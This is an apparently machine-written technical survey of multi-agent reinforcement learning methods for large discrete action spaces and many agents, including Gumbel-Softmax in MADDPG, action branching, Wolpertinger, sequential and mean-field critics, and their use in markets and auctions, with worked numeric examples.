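A large discrete action set enlarges a centralised critic's input, makes the best action harder to find and leaves most actions almost untried. MADDPG struggles even with small discrete action sets, because its actor learns from the gradient of the critic with respect to the action. The main remedies are to split actions into parts, describe them by features or choose them one agent at a time. Some of these need a central controller even after training.

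### How MADDPG handles discrete actions

A seller can change a price slightly, but there is no small change to make when choosing one of three advertisements. Such a choice is usually encoded as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the chosen action and a 0 for every other. The critic then has a gradient with respect to each entry, but the choice itself still changes abruptly, since a small change in the actor's scores usually leaves the chosen action the same.

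Lowe and colleagues used Gumbel-Softmax to get around this. Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG*, describe the version that MADDPG uses:

1. The actor gives each action a score. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 correspond to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.
2. The program adds random noise to each score, drawn as −ln(−ln u) with u uniform between 0 and 1. If the noise is 0.1, 1.3 and −0.4, the sums are 2.1, 2.3 and −0.4.
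3. The agent takes the action with the highest sum, here the second. Over many draws, this rule picks each action with exactly the probability in step 1.
4. The program also computes a smooth version of the choice, in which the weight of each action is exp(sum/τ) divided by the total over all actions. With a temperature τ of 1, the weights are 0.43, 0.53 and 0.04.
5. The critic receives the one-hot list (0, 1, 0), but the actor's update uses the slope of the smooth weights.

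With τ = 0.1, the weights in the example are 0.12, 0.88 and 0.00, close to the real choice. But the smooth version then changes almost as abruptly as the real choice, so its slopes are mostly near zero and occasionally very large. With τ = 10, the weights are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28, and the actor's scores barely affect them. The updates are steadier but biased, meaning their average differs from the true gradient. According to Tilbury and colleagues, the original MADDPG code uses τ = 1.

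Lowering the temperature does not always remove the bias. Suppose action A is worth 0, action B is worth 1, and x is the weight on B. The critic learns only from real choices, where x is 0 or 1, so the curve Q(x) = 3x² − 2x³ fits its data perfectly. Its slope, 6x − 6x², is 0 at both ends. The update uses the slope only at those points, so the actor never learns to prefer B at any temperature. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) states that a smaller temperature gives low bias and high variance in practice. However, *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, derives a bias term that remains as the temperature goes to zero, because the hard choice and the smooth one differ.

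Another option is to give the critic the smooth weights or the probabilities. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) uses the actor's probabilities because agents whose critic received one-hot actions never succeeded during training in a simulated StarCraft battle. This result comes from a single battle, and the method differs from MADDPG in other ways.

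COMA and MAPPO avoid the problem because their actors learn from the probability of the chosen action and do not need a gradient with respect to the action. *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026) uses the same approach for agents that choose both a discrete option and continuous settings for it. Its full method averages over all the discrete options instead of sampling one, which removes the sampling noise but requires a value for every option.

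### Does a better relaxation help?

Tilbury and colleagues changed only the way MADDPG estimates this gradient. They tested five versions on nine cooperative grid-world tasks, with five training runs each. One version used a lower temperature, another lowered the temperature during training, and a third, Gumbel-Rao, averaged the gradient estimate over several noise draws that lead to the same action.

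The fifth version, Gapped Straight-Through, replaces the noise with fixed adjustments. It raises the chosen action's score to the highest score if necessary, then lowers the others where needed so that each is at least 1 below it. If the second action is chosen in the example above, the scores 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 2 and 0.

| Version | Foraging, four agents and five items: best return | Warehouse, four robots: best return |
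|---|---|---|
| Original, τ = 1 | 0.33 | 2.68 |
| Lower temperature | 0.46 | 3.18 |
| Falling temperature | 0.24 | 2.23 |
| Gumbel-Rao | 0.43 | 3.17 |
| Gapped Straight-Through | 0.48 | 4.16 |

These were two of the harder tasks. On the easiest task, every version reached the maximum return of 1.00. The gain from a lower temperature supports the idea that bias was hurting MADDPG. The larger gain from Gapped Straight-Through is weaker evidence for this, because that method also changes the noise in the updates. Tilbury and colleagues tuned the new estimators but not the original, which may also have widened the gaps.

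The relaxation is quick to compute even with many actions. The original version took 135 microseconds with three actions and 154 with 1,000, and Gapped Straight-Through took about 2.5 times as long. Gumbel-Rao with 50 noise draws took 40 times as long as the original at 1,000 actions. But the grid worlds had only a handful of actions, so the study does not show how well any version learns with 1,000.

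### Ten agents with 1,000 actions each

Suppose ten agents each have 1,000 actions. With one-hot coding, each critic receives 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 action inputs. A first layer of 64 hidden units needs 640,000 weights for these inputs, or 6.4 million across ten separate critics. If the actions were prices, each critic could instead receive ten numbers, one per agent.

One-hot coding also discards information about which actions are similar. Prices of 500 and 501 have separate weights, so training on one does not update the first layer's weights for the other.

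With 10 agents and 1,000 actions each, searching all the joint actions requires comparing 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ values. Factorised methods reduce this to 10,000 for the team. An actor avoids the search by scoring all 1,000 of its own actions in one pass. But choosing the best action with a critic that takes the action as an input requires running the critic 1,000 times for each agent.

Exploration is harder to fix with faster code. Suppose each agent has 1,000 actions and chooses uniformly among them for 100,000 rounds. It tries each action about 100 times, but any particular pair of actions by two agents occurs only 0.1 times on average. If an agent instead plays its favourite action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise, it tries each of the others only about ten times.

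Learning from the probability of the chosen action also gets noisier as the number of actions grows. Suppose an agent chooses uniformly among 1,000 actions, and one of them earns a reward of 1. The estimated slope with respect to that action's probability is 1,000 when the agent picks it and 0 otherwise. The estimates correctly average 1, but their standard deviation is about 32. With ten actions it would be 3. Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Grid*, likewise conclude that the variance grows in proportion to the number of actions.

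### Splitting an action into parts

An action is often a combination of smaller choices. If a firm's 1,000 bids combine 40 price steps with 25 quantity steps, its actor can have 65 outputs, 40 for price and 25 for quantity. With ten firms, each critic then receives 650 action inputs instead of 10,000. In 100,000 rounds of uniform play, a firm tries each price about 2,500 times and each quantity about 4,000 times.

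Tavakoli, Pardo and Kormushev (2017), in *Action Branching Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to Q-learning for a single agent. A shared network processes the state, and separate branches then handle the parts of the action:

1. One branch estimates the state's value V. Each other branch estimates an advantage for every option in its own part.
2. Within each part, the program subtracts the average advantage and adds V. If V = 10 and three prices have advantages of 2, 5 and −1, their values are 10, 13 and 7.
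3. The agent takes the best option in each part.
4. All the branches learn from the same target, r + γ × (the average, over the parts, of the best option's value in the next state). If r = 1, γ = 0.9 and the two next values are 12 and 14, the target is 12.7.

On the hardest task tested, a simulated body with 17 joints and 33 settings per joint, the network needed only 561 action outputs to cover about 6.5 × 10²⁵ combinations, and it outperformed DDPG. A version with a separate network for each part of the action got worse quickly as the number of parts grew.

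If a firm's bid is split into parts, such as price and quantity, with a separate branch choosing each, the branches can share a reward because they all affect that firm's profit. This works even though competing firms can't share a reward with each other. But each branch chooses without access to the others' choices, so a firm may combine a price and a quantity that are each good on average but bad together.

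### Searching near a proposed action

Many actions have natural features, such as a price or the characteristics of a film. Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces*, use these features to place each action at a point in a continuous space. This list of features is called an embedding. Their method, Wolpertinger, works as follows:

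1. The actor proposes a point, which usually does not match any real action.
2. The program finds the k real actions closest to it.
3. The critic estimates the value of each, and the agent takes the best.
4. The critic learns from the action that the agent took. The actor learns from the critic's slope at the point it proposed.

The method does not need Gumbel-Softmax because the actor's output is continuous. The critic can also receive each action's features instead of a one-hot vector, so with two features per action, ten agents have 20 action inputs.

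The actor in Wolpertinger can propose a point next to a bad action, which is why k matters. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each nearby action is bad with probability p and then worth c less than the proposed point. The others are worth up to b more or less than it. The expected gap between the best of the k actions and the highest possible value is

pᵏ(c − b) + [2b/(k + 1)] × [(1 − pᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − p)].

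With p = 0.1, b = 1 and c = 2, the gap falls from 1.2 at k = 1 to 0.20 at k = 10 and 0.02 at k = 100, so most of the benefit comes from the first few neighbours.

In the experiments, checking a single action (k = 1) was enough to balance a pole with a million possible forces, but it failed on a recommendation task with 13,138 items, where similar items could have very different values. On that task, checking 5% or 10% of the items performed about as well as checking all of them. With exact search, the program ran 23 steps per second when it checked 1% of the items and 1.5 when it checked all of them.

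Exploration remained a problem. On the larger recommendation tasks, agents that explored uniformly typically performed half as well as agents that explored among items already known to be promising.

Finding the nearest actions also requires storing a list of every action, which Hoppe and colleagues consider infeasible once there are about 10¹⁰. They instead generate candidates by sampling each part of the action near the proposed point, then pick the one the critic values most highly. The actor moves towards an average of other sampled candidates, weighted by the critic's values, so its update does not rely on the critic's slope between real actions. One decision took 3.3 milliseconds with 5⁵ actions and 3.2 with 50⁵⁰. The method outperformed the alternatives on problems with up to 10³⁶ actions, but a few dozen samples cover only a tiny fraction of the neighbourhood. Improvement is guaranteed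 only when nearby actions have similar values.

Both methods were built for a single agent and are difficult to combine with MADDPG. They use the critic to choose among candidate actions even after training, but MADDPG's critic takes every agent's observations and actions as input, which an agent acting alone doesn't have. That agent would have to take the nearest action without checking it, or train a second critic that uses only its own observations.

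### Choosing one agent at a time

A team can also choose its joint action one agent at a time, with each agent knowing the actions already chosen. Ten agents with 1,000 actions each then compare 10,000 options in total instead of 10³⁰.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (Wen, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) bases its Multi-Agent Transformer on a theorem that justifies choosing actions one agent at a time. The theorem states that the advantage of a joint action equals the sum of the agents' advantages, each calculated given the actions of the agents before it. The game that VDN and QMIX failed to solve illustrates this. In that game, both agents receive 8 for (A, A), −12 if only one plays A, and 0 otherwise.

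- Under random play, the average reward is −4.44.
- If agent 1 chooses A, the average falls to −5.33, so its advantage is −0.89.
- If agent 2 then also chooses A, the reward is 8, so its advantage is +13.33.
- The sum is 12.44, which is the joint advantage, 8 − (−4.44).

Action A looks bad for agent 1 at first. Once agent 2 has learned to respond to A with A, action A is worth 8 to agent 1 and its other actions are worth 0.

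The Multi-Agent Transformer uses the type of network behind language models. Its encoder reads all the agents' observations, and its decoder produces their actions one at a time. Wen and colleagues report better results than MAPPO on StarCraft, simulated robots and football. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the order of the agents is a design choice, because early agents influence later ones.

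Aso-Mollar and Onaindia's supervisor method assigns actions to the agents in turn. In a task where cars cross a junction, its best run with four cars scored −0.34, close to the optimum, but the average was −1,860. They suspect that the method struggles when the agents' actions depend closely on one another, which is when a joint choice matters most. They did not compare it with a method that chooses joint actions directly.

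*ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sequence but lets the agents act at the same time. Each agent's choice depends on the action probabilities of the agents before it, rather than on the actions they choose. If every agent sees the full state, each can calculate these probabilities from copies of the others' policies. Otherwise, it learns to predict them from its own history.

The critics form a chain, each estimating the team's return after the earlier agents have chosen. Suppose three agents' critics estimate the return at 10 before anyone chooses, 12 after agent 1 chooses and 11 after agent 2 chooses, and the final reward and next state raise the estimate to 14. Ignoring discounting, the differences are +2, −1 and +3, which add up to the team's total gain of 4.

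ACPO outperformed MAPPO in a simulated warehouse with the same settings, and the gap widened with the number of robots, up to 12. When Matsunaga and colleagues gave MAPPO the predicted probabilities without the chained critics, it improved little, so the chained critics accounted for most of the gain. In StarCraft, QMIX still did better than ACPO in two of five battles. The number of network passes ACPO needs to compute the earlier agents' probabilities also grows with the square of the number of agents, reaching 45 for ten agents.

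All three sequential methods maximise a single team return. They do not suit competing agents, because letting one agent see another's action before choosing its own changes the game. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a player who sees the other's action first can always win.

| Method | What an agent needs when it acts | Central control when acting? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action splitting | Its own observation | No | Own or shared |
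| Wolpertinger, nearest action only | Its own observation | No | Own or shared |
| Wolpertinger, critic picks among k | Everything the critic receives | Yes, if the critic is centralised | Own or shared |
| Multi-Agent Transformer | All observations and the earlier agents' actions | Yes | Shared |
| Supervisor | An instruction from the supervisor | Yes | Sum of all rewards |
| ACPO | Its own observations, plus copies or predictions of earlier agents' policies | No | Shared |

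### Auctions with bundles

In a combinatorial auction, bidders can bid for bundles of items. There are 2ᵐ possible bundles of m different items, including the empty one, so 20 items give 1,048,576. A centralised critic can handle this easily if it receives each bidder's bundle as 20 yes-or-no numbers, one per item. Three bidders then need 60 inputs, compared with about 3.1 million with one-hot encoding. But each bidder still has to find a good bundle among the 1,048,576.

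Splitting the bid into 20 yes-or-no choices can fail when items are worth more together. Suppose three radio licences are worth 10 as a set and nothing otherwise, and each costs 3. Buying all three earns 1. While the other two choices are random, adding a licence completes the set a quarter of the time, so it is worth 2.5 on average, less than its price of 3, and the branch for each licence learns not to buy. If the bidder chose the licences in sequence, the last choice could depend on the earlier ones, but Tavakoli and colleagues warn that errors in the value estimates build up along such a sequence.

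Governments often sell radio spectrum in iterative combinatorial auctions, where bidders revise their bids over many rounds as prices rise. d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made learning feasible by shrinking the auction:

- They sold one full licence and four identical licences with less usable bandwidth. A bidder only had to choose how many of each it wanted, which gives 2 × 5 = 10 bundles instead of 32.
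- They used two bidders, and later three, instead of the dozens in some real auctions.
- They started the auction partway through. They also redrew the bidders' valuations when a game would last too long or one bidder was too weak to compete. With ten bundles, every extra round multiplies a bidder's possible bid sequences by up to ten.
- They gave each bidder between one and seven possible sets of valuations, so rivals had only a few possibilities to consider.

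The two-bidder games had at most about 700 situations that a bidder could tell apart. Each bidder learned from its own profit, with a small extra penalty during training to break ties. d'Eon and colleagues used PPO and Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation (MCCFR) rather than MADDPG. MCCFR keeps a table of how much better each alternative bid would have done in each situation. Most of the best PPO versions used a network that applied the same calculation to the features of every bundle, so experience with one bundle also informed the others.

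They checked the results with NashConv, the sum of all the bidders' optimality deficits. After the program replaced each policy with its most likely action in every situation, NashConv was exactly zero in 904 of 1,000 runs. This is much stronger evidence of equilibrium than most of the market studies above provide, and the check was possible because the games were small.

Adding a third bidder and a fifth lower-bandwidth licence increased the size of the games to between 8,000 and 40,000 situations. The program could calculate NashConv within an hour for only 46 of 100 runs of the table-based method, and in those runs it was at most 0.03. Almost all the PPO runs that could be checked had a NashConv above 3.

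The simplifications also affected the economic conclusion. d'Eon and colleagues compared two ways of handling bidders who ask to give up licences at the same time. The auctioneer could process each bidder's whole request in turn, or process the licences one by one in random order. With two bidders and at least three possible valuations each, the licence-by-licence rule could produce longer auctions and more revenue. With three bidders, the result reversed. The larger games also had price steps of 20% instead of 5%, so the extra bidder may not be the only reason for the reversal.

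## Which smaller critics cope with many agents, and what do they leave out?

A critic can cope with many agents if it takes in only the nearest ones, a weighted summary of them all, pairs of agents, or the others' average action. Each choice assumes that whatever the critic leaves out hardly affects the agent's return. This assumption holds in some markets, where a firm's profit depends on its rivals only through their total output. It fails when it matters which rival did what, for example because one sells a closer substitute.

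### The nearest neighbours

MADDPG-K, the method that Jensen and Goppelsroeder proposed in April 2026, keeps MADDPG's actors and separate rewards and changes only what each critic receives:

1. After every step, the program computes the distance between every two agents and lists each agent's K nearest neighbours, both before and after the step.
2. It stores these lists in the replay buffer with the observations, actions and rewards.
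3. Critic i receives agent i's observation and action, followed by those of its K neighbours, from nearest to farthest.
4. The critic's target uses the neighbours from after the step and the actions their target actors would choose.

The critic then takes input from K + 1 agents, regardless of the total number of agents. The program still computes n(n − 1)/2 distances per step, or 435 for 30 agents, but these require far less computation than the matrix multiplications that cause MADDPG's n² growth.

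Jensen and Goppelsroeder tested the method with K = 2 on cooperative navigation, with three to nine agents and ten runs per setting. With three agents it matched MADDPG, as expected, because each agent's two neighbours are then all the other agents. In larger groups it learned faster than MADDPG and reached higher rewards. Its lead was largest with five agents and shrank in larger groups. They expect MADDPG to overtake it once groups are large enough for the missing information to matter. On the deception task with one adversary, they found no significant difference between the two methods at any group size.

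Part of the benefit could come from the sorting, since the critic doesn't have to learn which agents are closest. The tie with three agents is evidence against this, because the critic's input was sorted there too. Navigation is also a mild test of leaving agents out, because each agent's own observation already contains the relative positions of all the others. The critic mainly loses the distant agents' velocities and actions.

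Choosing agents by distance fails when distance is a poor guide to influence. Firms in a market have no natural distance between them, and a lookout on the far side of a map may matter more than the nearest teammate. Agents left off the list become part of a changing environment, as all other agents are for an independent learner. Jensen and Goppelsroeder suggest learning a better measure of distance but did not try it.

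### Learning whom to attend to

Attention replaces the fixed rule with learned weights. Iqbal and Sha (2018), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced MAAC, whose critic for agent i has the form

Qᵢ = fᵢ(eᵢ, xᵢ), with xᵢ = Σ αⱼvⱼ, summed over the other agents j.

The list of numbers eᵢ encodes agent i's observation and action, and vⱼ does the same for agent j. The weights αⱼ are positive and add up to 1. Each is proportional to exp(score), where the score is a learned measure of how relevant agent j is to agent i at that moment. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the three encodings were the single numbers 5, 1 and 1, the summary xᵢ would be about 4.1, compared with 2.3 for a plain average.

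The summary has the same length for any number of agents. The critics share the networks that produce the scores and encodings, but each has its own fᵢ. Each critic also learns from its own reward, so MAAC also works when the agents are opponents.

Iqbal and Sha compared MAAC with a version of MADDPG that used the same underlying learning algorithm and about the same number of parameters, running each method six times. In a task where hunters collect treasure and deliver it to banks, MAAC's lead grew from 17% with four agents to 98% with eight and 208% with twelve.

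A version of MAAC with equal, fixed attention weights did about as well as full MAAC on this task. On cooperative navigation it scored −1.76 per episode, against −1.74 for full MAAC and −2.09 for MADDPG. So the gain on these two tasks came from the short summary or the shared networks, and learning whom to attend to added little.

Attention did matter in a task with four rovers that cannot see and four towers that can. Each episode pairs every rover with a random tower, which guides it by sending one of five messages. A rover's reward depends only on its distance from its own destination. MAAC with equal attention weights did poorly. Full MAAC learned to put most of a rover's attention weight on its paired tower, although the input did not identify the pairing. MADDPG also did well with eight agents but got worse as the group grew, while MAAC did not.

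Attention shortens the critic's input, but every agent's observation and action must still be collected to compute the summary. Because the weights add up to 1, the summary doesn't show how many agents there are. With equal weights, two rivals that make 4 units each give the same summary as twenty rivals that do. This does no harm while the number of rivals stays fixed. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) adds attention to the actor as well, so agents need one another's information even after training.

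### Adding up pairs

A coordination graph connects the agents whose actions affect one another directly. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, write the team's value as

Q(s, a) = average of fᵢ(aᵢ) over the agents + average of fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) over the connected pairs.

With no connections, this is VDN. One connection is enough for the game that VDN and QMIX failed on, where two agents get 8, −12 or 0, because f₁₂ can hold all nine rewards. For ten agents with 30 actions each, the 45 possible pairs need 45 × 900 = 40,500 values, while a joint table needs about 5.9 × 10¹⁴.

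Agents find the best joint action by exchanging messages. Suppose agent 2 is connected to agents 1 and 3, agents 1 and 2 earn 5 if both choose A, and agents 2 and 3 earn 8 if both choose B. Agent 1 sends agent 2 the most that their pair can earn for each of agent 2's actions, which is 5 for A and 0 for B. Agent 3 sends 0 for A and 8 for B. Agent 2 adds these up to get 5 for A and 8 for B, and chooses B. If the connections form a loop, the messages may never settle.

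Böhmer and colleagues use one neural network to estimate the payoffs for all pairs of agents, so experience with one pair also trains the estimates for the others. Their method was the only one they tested that solved the harder versions of a chase game that penalises agents for attacking alone, and it beat QMIX in some StarCraft battles.

Coordination graphs require the agents to communicate every time they act. *Context-Aware Sparse Deep Coordination Graphs* (2021) describes this as impractical for most applications with limited computing power and bandwidth, and tries to learn graphs with fewer connections. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses attention to set the strength of each connection from the agents' observations, so nobody has to specify the graph beforehand.

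The assumption that pairs are enough fails when three or more agents matter jointly. In the game where ten agents earn 1 only if all of them choose action 1, the sum of pairwise terms that best fits the rewards under random play gives the winning joint action a value of 0.055 instead of 1. It still ranks that action first, but a team using this estimate to choose between the game and a safe reward of 0.5 would wrongly take the safe reward.

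Coordination graphs also need a shared reward, because message passing searches for the joint action with the highest total value. In the duopoly, the industry's profit is a sum of terms that each involve one firm or a pair of firms, so a graph could represent it exactly. The firms would then find the cartel's output.

### Replacing everyone else with their average

Mean-field learning comes from physics, where a particle's many interactions become one interaction with an average. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to the critic. For an agent i with m neighbours, the derivation goes as follows:

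1. Assume that the value is an average over pairs: Qᵢ(s, a) = (1/m) Σ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, aₖ), summed over the neighbours k.
2. Write each neighbour's action as a one-hot vector and let ā be the average of these vectors. If three of four neighbours choose "up" and one chooses "down", ā = (0.75, 0.25).
3. Write aₖ = ā + δₖ and expand each term around ā. This gives Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā), plus a slope times δₖ, plus a curvature term that depends on the square of δₖ.
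4. Average over the neighbours. The δₖ add up to zero, so the slope terms disappear.
5. Drop the curvature terms, which leaves Qᵢ(s, a) ≈ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā).

Yang and colleagues prove that the curvature terms are bounded and argue that they tend to cancel among similar neighbours. The terms may not cancel when actions are quantities. For example, if a payoff depends on the square of a rival's output, two rivals producing 2 and 6 have an average squared output of 20, but squaring their average output gives 16.

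With one-hot actions, step 5 need not lose anything. If a neighbour's "up" is worth 4 to agent i and "down" is worth 0, and three of the four neighbours choose "up", their average value is 3, the same as the 0.75 × 4 given by their average action. The main restriction comes from step 1, which applies the same function to every neighbour, so it can't matter which of them chose "up".

The learning rule is ordinary Q-learning with ā as an extra input:

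Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā) + α[rᵢ + γvᵢ(s′)],

where α is the learning rate and vᵢ(s′) is the expected value of the next state, given the agents' current policies. The reward is agent i's own. In a one-step example with α = 0.1, an agent that earns 2 for pointing the same way as all four neighbours moves its estimate from 0.82 to 0.94.

An agent that chooses actions with this Q-function needs the average action ā before the others have acted, so it uses the average from the previous step. *Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025) identifies this as a source of delay. For example, if 100 drivers choose between two roads and each takes the one that was emptier last time, they all switch together and are always on the crowded road. Agents avoid this extreme by choosing actions at random with probabilities proportional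 to exp(βQᵢ). The 2018 paper prints −β, which would favour the worst action, and *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the correct sign.

Yang and colleagues prove that the values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium under the strong condition that every one-step game arising in training has an equilibrium that is either best for everyone or a saddle point. At a saddle point, no agent loses if the others deviate. The duopoly's equilibrium is neither, since both firms would earn more as a cartel and either firm loses when its rival expands. Yang and colleagues say that learning seems to work in practice even when the condition fails.

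### From 64 soldiers to thousands of agents

In the first of the three tasks used in the 2018 experiments, each of N agents picks a number from 0 to 9, and the team's reward is highest when the sum is a little above 400. All methods did well with 100 agents. With 500 and 1,000 agents, the two mean-field methods still learned, but four others failed, including a version of MADDPG for discrete actions.

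The result for 100 agents means little, because random choices add up to about 450, which already earns about 98% of the maximum reward. With 500 agents, random choices add up to about 2,250, where the reward is practically zero, so the larger tests depended on finding any reward at all.

In the second task, 400 agents on a grid each point up or down and earn more for matching their four neighbours. This is the Ising model of magnetism, and mean-field Q-learning closely reproduced a standard simulation of it, including the temperature at which the agents' alignment breaks down. The task suits the method because neighbours are interchangeable by design.

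The third task was a battle between two armies of 64 agents. Mean-field Q-learning beat independent Q-learning, but the mean-field actor-critic lost to it, so the average did not help every algorithm. Yang and colleagues left out MADDPG because its critic cannot handle a group that shrinks as soldiers die.

By 2026, the same kinds of task were being used to test much larger groups. *Mean-Field Diffuser* learns from recorded play and achieved the best return in most settings, with some of its largest gains above 1,000 agents. The error from its mean-field approximation has a bound proportional to H²/√N, for N agents and episodes of H steps. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 cuts the bound tenfold, while doubling the episode length quadruples it. The method trains one policy to maximise the average reward of all agents, which for competing sellers would again be the cartel's goal.

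Another approach is to learn which summary to use. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (Makkar, Unger and colleagues, 2026) studies a routing game with 25 pairs of origins and destinations and 16 routes for each, or 400 combinations. A driver's delay depends only on how crowded each of 56 road segments is, so 56 numbers can replace the shares of drivers in all 400 combinations. With the same number of parameters and training budget, a network that learned such a summary predicted rewards better and produced policies closer to equilibrium than networks that did not fully use this structure.

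Makkar and colleagues also prove that the current summary may not determine an action's value, because two populations that look the same now can behave differently later, which changes the later rewards. A critic that receives every agent's action has the same problem, so the summary does not cause it.

All these methods assume that agents are largely interchangeable, which is why *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the approach "far from being universal". Results on mean-field games are also hard to compare across papers, because *Bench-MFG* (2026) was a first attempt at a common set of tests.

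### Why some markets need only two numbers

Extend the duopoly to n firms that produce for free and sell at a price of 12 minus total output. Firm i's profit is

qᵢ × (12 − qᵢ − Q₋ᵢ),

where Q₋ᵢ is the total output of all the others. A critic that receives qᵢ and Q₋ᵢ can predict this profit exactly, whether there are two firms or two thousand. Its slope with respect to qᵢ, which the actor learns from, is 12 − 2qᵢ − Q₋ᵢ and depends on the same two numbers.

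Using the others' total output in place of their separate outputs reduces the experience a critic needs even more than it reduces the number of inputs. Suppose ten firms each choose an output from 0 to 29 units. There are about 5.9 × 10¹⁴ joint actions, but only 30 × 262 = 7,860 combinations of a firm's own output and the others' total. In 100,000 rounds, a firm would meet each combination about 13 times on average, although middle totals would come up far more often than extreme ones.

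The critic must still take in the firm's own effect on the price. Mean-field games, the theory behind much of this work, assume that one agent is too small to change the total. A firm that learned under this assumption would treat the price as given and expand as long as the price was above its cost of zero. The error is large with few firms and fades as their number grows:

| Firms | Output of each at equilibrium | Equilibrium price | Price if firms ignore their own effect |
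|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |

The right summary also depends on the rules of the market. When the cheapest seller serves everyone, a firm needs to know the lowest rival price. If two rivals charge 50 and 150, a firm that charges 90 is below their average of 100 but sells nothing.

### Markets where the total misleads

The argument fails for differentiated goods because some rivals take more customers than others. Suppose firm 1's price is 12 − q₁ − 0.9q₂ − 0.1q₃, so firm 2 sells a close substitute and firm 3 a distant one. If firm 1 makes 2 units, firm 2 makes 6 and firm 3 makes 2, firm 1 earns 8.8. If firms 2 and 3 swap outputs, their total is still 8, but firm 1 earns 15.2. A critic that receives only that total would predict the same value for both cases, somewhere in between. Weighted totals would fix this, and attention could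 in principle learn the weights.

A dominant firm can badly distort an estimate of total output made from a sample, even though it does not change the profit formula when goods are identical, because only the total counts. Suppose 999 firms make 1 unit each and one firm makes 999, for a total of 1,998. A random sample of 100 firms misses the large one 90% of the time, and scaling up the sample then gives an estimate of 1,000. If the sample includes the large firm, the estimate is 10,980. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) acknowledges that its method can handle only mild differences between agents. Designers can keep a dominant firm as a separate input and average the rest, or average within groups, as Alibaba's bidding system did with its advertisers.

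When power lines have limited capacity, a firm's profit depends on where its rivals are. Suppose firm 1 makes 3 units, its rivals make 6, and a power line can carry only 1 unit into firm 1's region. If the rivals are in the same region, the price there is 3 and firm 1 earns 9. If they are on the other side of the line, only 1 of their units arrives, the price is 8 and firm 1 earns 24. The critic then needs each region's total output and the state of the lines, much as it needs 56 numbers in the routing game.

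### An order book as the critic's input

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Automated Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading…*, replaced the other agents' observations and actions with market data. Eight households, four with solar panels, trade electricity every hour. Each has a battery and chooses how much to charge it and what price to bid. The auction matches the highest bids with the lowest offers at the midpoint of the two prices, and the utility company handles whatever remains. Each household learns from its own bill.

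In DA-MADDPG, the method of Qiu and colleagues, the critic receives a household's own observation and action, plus the order book without that household's order. This input grows linearly with the number of agents, because by their formula the book has an entry for every other trader. Qiu and colleagues say that their method avoids an input that grows "exponentially", but MADDPG's input also grows only linearly. With eight households, MADDPG's critic receives 48 numbers and DA-MADDPG's receives 20, made up of the household's own six and a price and a quantity for each of the seven others. With 100 households, the figures would be 600 and 204, a reduction of about two thirds.

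The critic leaves out the other agents' demand and battery levels. This loses nothing for the current hour if the critic receives the order book from before the auction, because those orders determine who trades with whom and at what price. The paper is unclear about whether the critic receives this version, since the book its auctioneer publishes no longer contains the matched orders. Later hours also depend on how full the other batteries are, which the order book shows only indirectly.

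In ten runs, DA-MADDPG reached lower total bills than MADDPG and three independent learners. The eight households' bills came to $30.78, compared with $35.47 when traders set random prices and $38.32 without local trading. These totals imply savings of 13.2% and 19.7%, although the paper reports 16.69% for the second. Lower total bills show that the households traded more with one another, but they don't show that each was playing its best reply to the others. Qiu and colleagues left larger groups and network limits to future work, so their claim about scale is based on eight households.

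### One policy for each type of agent

If agents affect one another only through a common limit, they may not need a centralised critic at all. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, whose electricity system ran with up to 1,000 buildings, state three conditions. Each agent acts on its own state, its actions do not affect the others' states, and the total reward is a sum of terms that each depend on one agent. Each type of building can then learn alone, with the reward

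−(cost of its electricity) − λ × (electricity it takes from the grid),

where λ is the penalty that coordinates the buildings. Training covers values of λ from 0 to 15 and always involves one building at a time, so the 1,000 buildings appear only afterwards. Each then raises its λ if it uses more than its share of the limit and lowers it if it uses less.

Neighbours need to average their penalties. In a group of seven buildings without averaging, the two with double demand pushed their penalties to the maximum, and the group stayed under the limit only by postponing more and more of its demand. When neighbours did average, the group's costs were within 0.1% of those under a single penalty set centrally.

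The method assumes that λ contains everything a building needs to know about the others. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues exclude competitive games and tasks such as traffic, where one vehicle slows another. They also assume that the buildings' use doesn't affect the price of electricity. If the price rose with total use, each building's cost would depend on the others, as profits do in the duopoly, and training each building alone would no longer be enough. The method also relies on the buildings cooperating, because λ is only a signal and they aren't charged for it. A building that cared only about its own costs could set its penalty to zero and leave the others to stay under the limit.

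## Is a centralised critic better than independent learning?

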